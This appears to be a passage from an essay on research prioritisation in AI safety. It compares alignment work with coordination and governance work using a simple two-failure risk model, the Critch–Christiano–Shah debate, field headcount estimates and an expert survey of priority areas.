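His score is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that alignment research brings powerful systems into use sooner. He predicted that interpretability would become a crucial bottleneck in many companies' product development. If so, progress in interpretability should also lead to earlier releases. Presumably he thought the benefits for accountability and treaties outweighed the lost time. He warned, though, that he might become less enthusiastic if the field came to serve only commercial or military goals.

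### A model with two failures

The value of each kind of research also depends on whether a catastrophe requires failures of both alignment and coordination or just one of them. Critch and Christiano's dispute about the Production Web was largely about this question. To see how much it matters, suppose alignment fails with probability a = 0.1 and coordination fails independently with probability c = 0.3.

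If either failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, people are safe only when both efforts succeed. The risk is then 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c), which is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.37. If a catastrophe requires both failures, the risk is a × c, or 0.03.

| Change | Fall in risk if either failure is enough | Fall in risk if it takes both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cut a by 0.01, to 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Cut c by 0.01, to 0.29 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
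| Cut a by a tenth, to 0.09 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Cut c by a tenth, to 0.27 | 0.027 | 0.003 |

If either failure alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, better alignment helps only when coordination succeeds (70 per cent of the time), and better coordination helps only when alignment succeeds (90 per cent). Reducing the probability of failure by 0.01 is therefore worth more in coordination. If a catastrophe requires both failures, better alignment helps only when coordination fails (30 per cent), and better coordination helps only when alignment fails (10 per cent). The same reduction is then worth three times as much in alignment.

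Someone who doesn't know which case is right can weight them by their probabilities. If she gives each case a 50 per cent chance, the two kinds of research are equally good for equal cuts of 0.01, whatever a and c are. If she thinks it more likely that either failure alone is enough, she should work on whichever failure is more probable.

The answer changes if each kind of research cuts the probability of the failure it addresses by a tenth of its value. Coordination research then does nearly four times as much good when either failure is enough, because a tenth of 0.3 is three times a tenth of 0.1. When it takes both failures, the two kinds of research do equal good, because cutting either number in a product by a tenth cuts the product by a tenth.

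Neglectedness can break this tie. Suppose that doubling the number of people in a field cuts its chance of failure by a tenth. If 500 people work on alignment and 50 on coordination, that takes 500 more people in alignment but only 50 in coordination. Each new coordination researcher then does ten times as much good, on average, as each new alignment researcher. But if coordination is harder to improve, so that doubling the field cuts c by only a hundredth, new researchers in both fields do the same amount of good on average.

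An interpretability project might reduce both chances of failure. If it cut each by 0.005, the risk would fall by about 0.008 if either failure alone is enough and by about 0.002 if both are needed. Each figure lies between those for alignment and coordination research. Such a project is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know which case is right, though we can't learn from the model whether any real project would reduce both chances equally.

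### What independence leaves out

A coordination failure can cause an alignment failure. For example, two companies in a race may skip safety work that they would have done under an agreement. Suppose coordination fails with probability c = 0.3, and alignment fails 10 per cent of the time overall but 20 per cent of the time when coordination fails. If a catastrophe requires both failures, the risk is 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, twice what it would be if the failures were independent. Cutting c by 0.01 then lowers the risk by 0.002 instead of 0.001, because better coordination also prevents some alignment failures.

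Progress in one field can also make the other field's problem worse. If better alignment leads to earlier release, as Critch fears, governments have less time to reach an agreement and c goes up. If either failure is enough, raising c by about 0.008 cancels the benefit of cutting a by 0.01. If both failures are needed, c would have to rise by about 0.033. Better alignment could also lower c, since honest AI advisers might make it easier for governments to agree.

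The model also treats each failure as something that either happens or doesn't, so it can't represent a system that is slightly misaligned or an agreement that most countries keep. It doesn't estimate how much a researcher can change a or c, which is what she most needs to know.

### What people in the debate recommend

Shah's best guess was that technical researchers would do more good by working on intent alignment, other things being equal. But he thought it mattered more which of the two topics a given person found more interesting. This fits the example of the two fields, where a sixfold difference in productivity outweighed a fivefold difference in value. Productivity differences that large are plausible in research, because a bored researcher may produce very little.

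His other views from that period help explain the guess. He had put the chance of an existentially bad failure of intent alignment at about 10 per cent if nobody made a special effort to protect the long-term future. He was also much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would cope with AI, which makes c smaller in the model. If c is 0.05 and either failure is enough, cutting a by a tenth lowers the risk by 0.0095 and cutting c by a tenth lowers it by 0.0045, so alignment research helps more. If both failures are needed, as Shah thought they were in the Production Web, the two cuts still lower the risk equally. His preference for alignment must then rest on something outside the model, such as how much technical researchers can achieve in each field.

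Critch strongly agreed with Shah that interest is important. He complained that when he said alignment wasn't the most valuable work on the margin, people thought he was telling them not to do it. He wanted to change a situation where nearly everyone worried about extinction from AI worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation. Christiano replied that some of Critch's earlier statements had come close to telling people not to work on alignment. Shah later said Critch had convinced him that settling which kind of work was better on the margin wasn't very important.

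Christiano ranked better cooperation above some forms of cognitive enhancement and below more accurate beliefs, but a computer scientist can't choose what to study from this ranking alone, because someone could improve cooperation through law, software or education. On the choice of research topic, he said multi-agent reinforcement learning and computational social choice would not be near the top of his personal list. He claimed that alignment was among the best ways to deal with misaligned AI in particular, not that it was the most important thing to work on.

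Forethought recommended in 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of people in the existential risk field focus on speeding up helpful AI applications. It thought more than half of the field might reasonably work on related projects once those applications became very important. It presented both figures as judgments rather than calculations.

Coordination tools are only one of Forethought's three groups of applications. Another group helps people understand what is happening, for example through better forecasts. The third deals with specific dangers and includes automating alignment research. Someone who builds software to do alignment research would therefore count towards the 30 per cent, and so would someone who builds software to monitor treaties. Dividing the 30 per cent equally among the three groups would give coordination tools 10 per cent, but Forethought doesn't propose an equal division.

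Forethought argues that this work is often better than direct technical research because it can direct much more AI labour towards useful tasks and because few people have explored it. Neither reason is specific to coordination. A cheap AI system that tests other systems for deception would also direct a lot of AI labour towards safety. Forethought also thinks many people can contribute to this work more easily than to politics, where they compete for a few influential positions.

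### How many people work on each problem

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed recent count, estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 300 and 100, though part of the increase comes from the 2025 count including more organisations. The estimates are informed guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn and published work.

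The technical list puts each organisation in a single category. "Multi-agent alignment" contains two groups with 11 people in total, less than 2 per cent of the technical total. Eight are in the group led by Vincent Conitzer, who argued that social choice theory should guide alignment, and three are at a company called Softmax. The ten interpretability groups have 122 people, which supports Critch's prediction that the area would become much less neglected. But 40 of those people are at Anthropic, whose safety staff are all counted under interpretability even though the company does many other kinds of safety research.

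These figures can make coordination research look more neglected than it is, because "multi-agent alignment" isn't the same thing as coordination research. One more person would add 9 per cent to the group of 11, compared with less than 0.2 per cent to a field of 600. But MIRI is listed among the non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group with five people, although it publishes research on verifying agreements. Forethought has eight people on the same list. Adding both organisations to the 11 would bring the group to 24, and one more person would then add only 4 per cent.

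The count also leaves out other relevant people, including those at RAND, which published Baker and Kulp's work on verification. It lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind, a figure based on the company's safety agenda and output, so it may well omit the people who built the Habermas Machine. Academics who study voting rules or auctions for other purposes are also missing, and there may be hundreds of them. Whether to include them depends on how useful their work is for AI. Critch pointed out that most research in computational social choice hadn't been done with existential safety in mind, and he measured neglect by progress instead of counting people.

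The number of alignment researchers is just as uncertain. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, which means improving a model's behaviour by repeatedly adjusting its output. This count includes the post-training teams at most AI companies, which train models after the initial stage, and much of their work also improves the product. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) suggests that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Both estimates can be right only if Olson leaves out many of the people Arb includes.

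Arb Research also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 per cent of the staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one of them. Alignment may therefore be neglected compared with the effort to make AI more powerful, even if it has far more people than coordination research. But we can't use the review to settle how alignment and coordination research compare, because it deliberately leaves out policy, strategy and most work on restraining AI capabilities, including much of the research on verifying a slowdown.

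Any such count also goes out of date quickly. According to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the number of technical researchers grows by about 21 per cent a year, which would double it in under four years. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than estimated. The author replied that a change of method could explain part of these upward revisions.

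Funding is harder to compare because no published breakdown of AI safety funding appears to separate coordination research from everything else. The best-known specialist funder is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which started in 2021 with a philanthropic commitment of $15 million and appears on neither list of organisations. But its calls for proposals mostly concern the cooperative abilities and tendencies of AI systems. Its grants are therefore better evidence about the neglect of research on AI agents than about the neglect of research that helps people and institutions agree.

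### What experts and funders call priorities

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical AI safety and security from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance was the extent to which solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. Tractability was the extent to which an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25.

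| Highest-scoring areas | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
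| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |

Neglectedness has no separate rating, but the tractability question partly covers it because it is about what additional money would achieve. The importance question is less suited to this debate because 100 deaths is very far from extinction, so an area could score highly by preventing moderately large accidents.

The ranking is also fragile. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and different people rated different areas, mostly ones they knew well. Just three people rated the importance of the winning area, and it would have dropped to third place if one of them had given it 4 instead of 5. O'Brien and colleagues recruited many participants by inviting people who had written important papers in each area, so many were probably judging their own field. The researchers describe the results as no more than a rough guide.

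Every multi-agent research area ranked in the top 30 in the *Expert Survey* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), according to the survey's online summary. This is some evidence that experts take interactions among AI systems seriously. It isn't evidence about voting rules, negotiation tools or treaties, because O'Brien and colleagues intentionally left out governance and research on how AI and society affect each other. They included only technical work on AI models or their immediate surroundings.

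Confidential computing, which lets a machine process data without exposing it to whoever runs the machine, is relevant to verification. Experts considered it one of eight areas that were very important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for such work. Harack and Trager similarly think that verifying what data centres compute would take five years of serious effort. A single researcher with a small grant may achieve little here, but could be valuable as part of a large team.

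Recent lists of priorities also cover AI agents more than human institutions. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) places "Infrastructure and institutions for AI agents" under societal resilience, next to monitoring and incident response. The research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, has three aims. The first two are to understand how misalignment arises and to develop better ways of measuring and preventing it. The third includes multi-agent risks and the oversight of AI systems with superhuman abilities. A researcher who studies groups of AI agents could probably find a place in this agenda, but it would be much harder for one who wants to design a voting rule for an international body.
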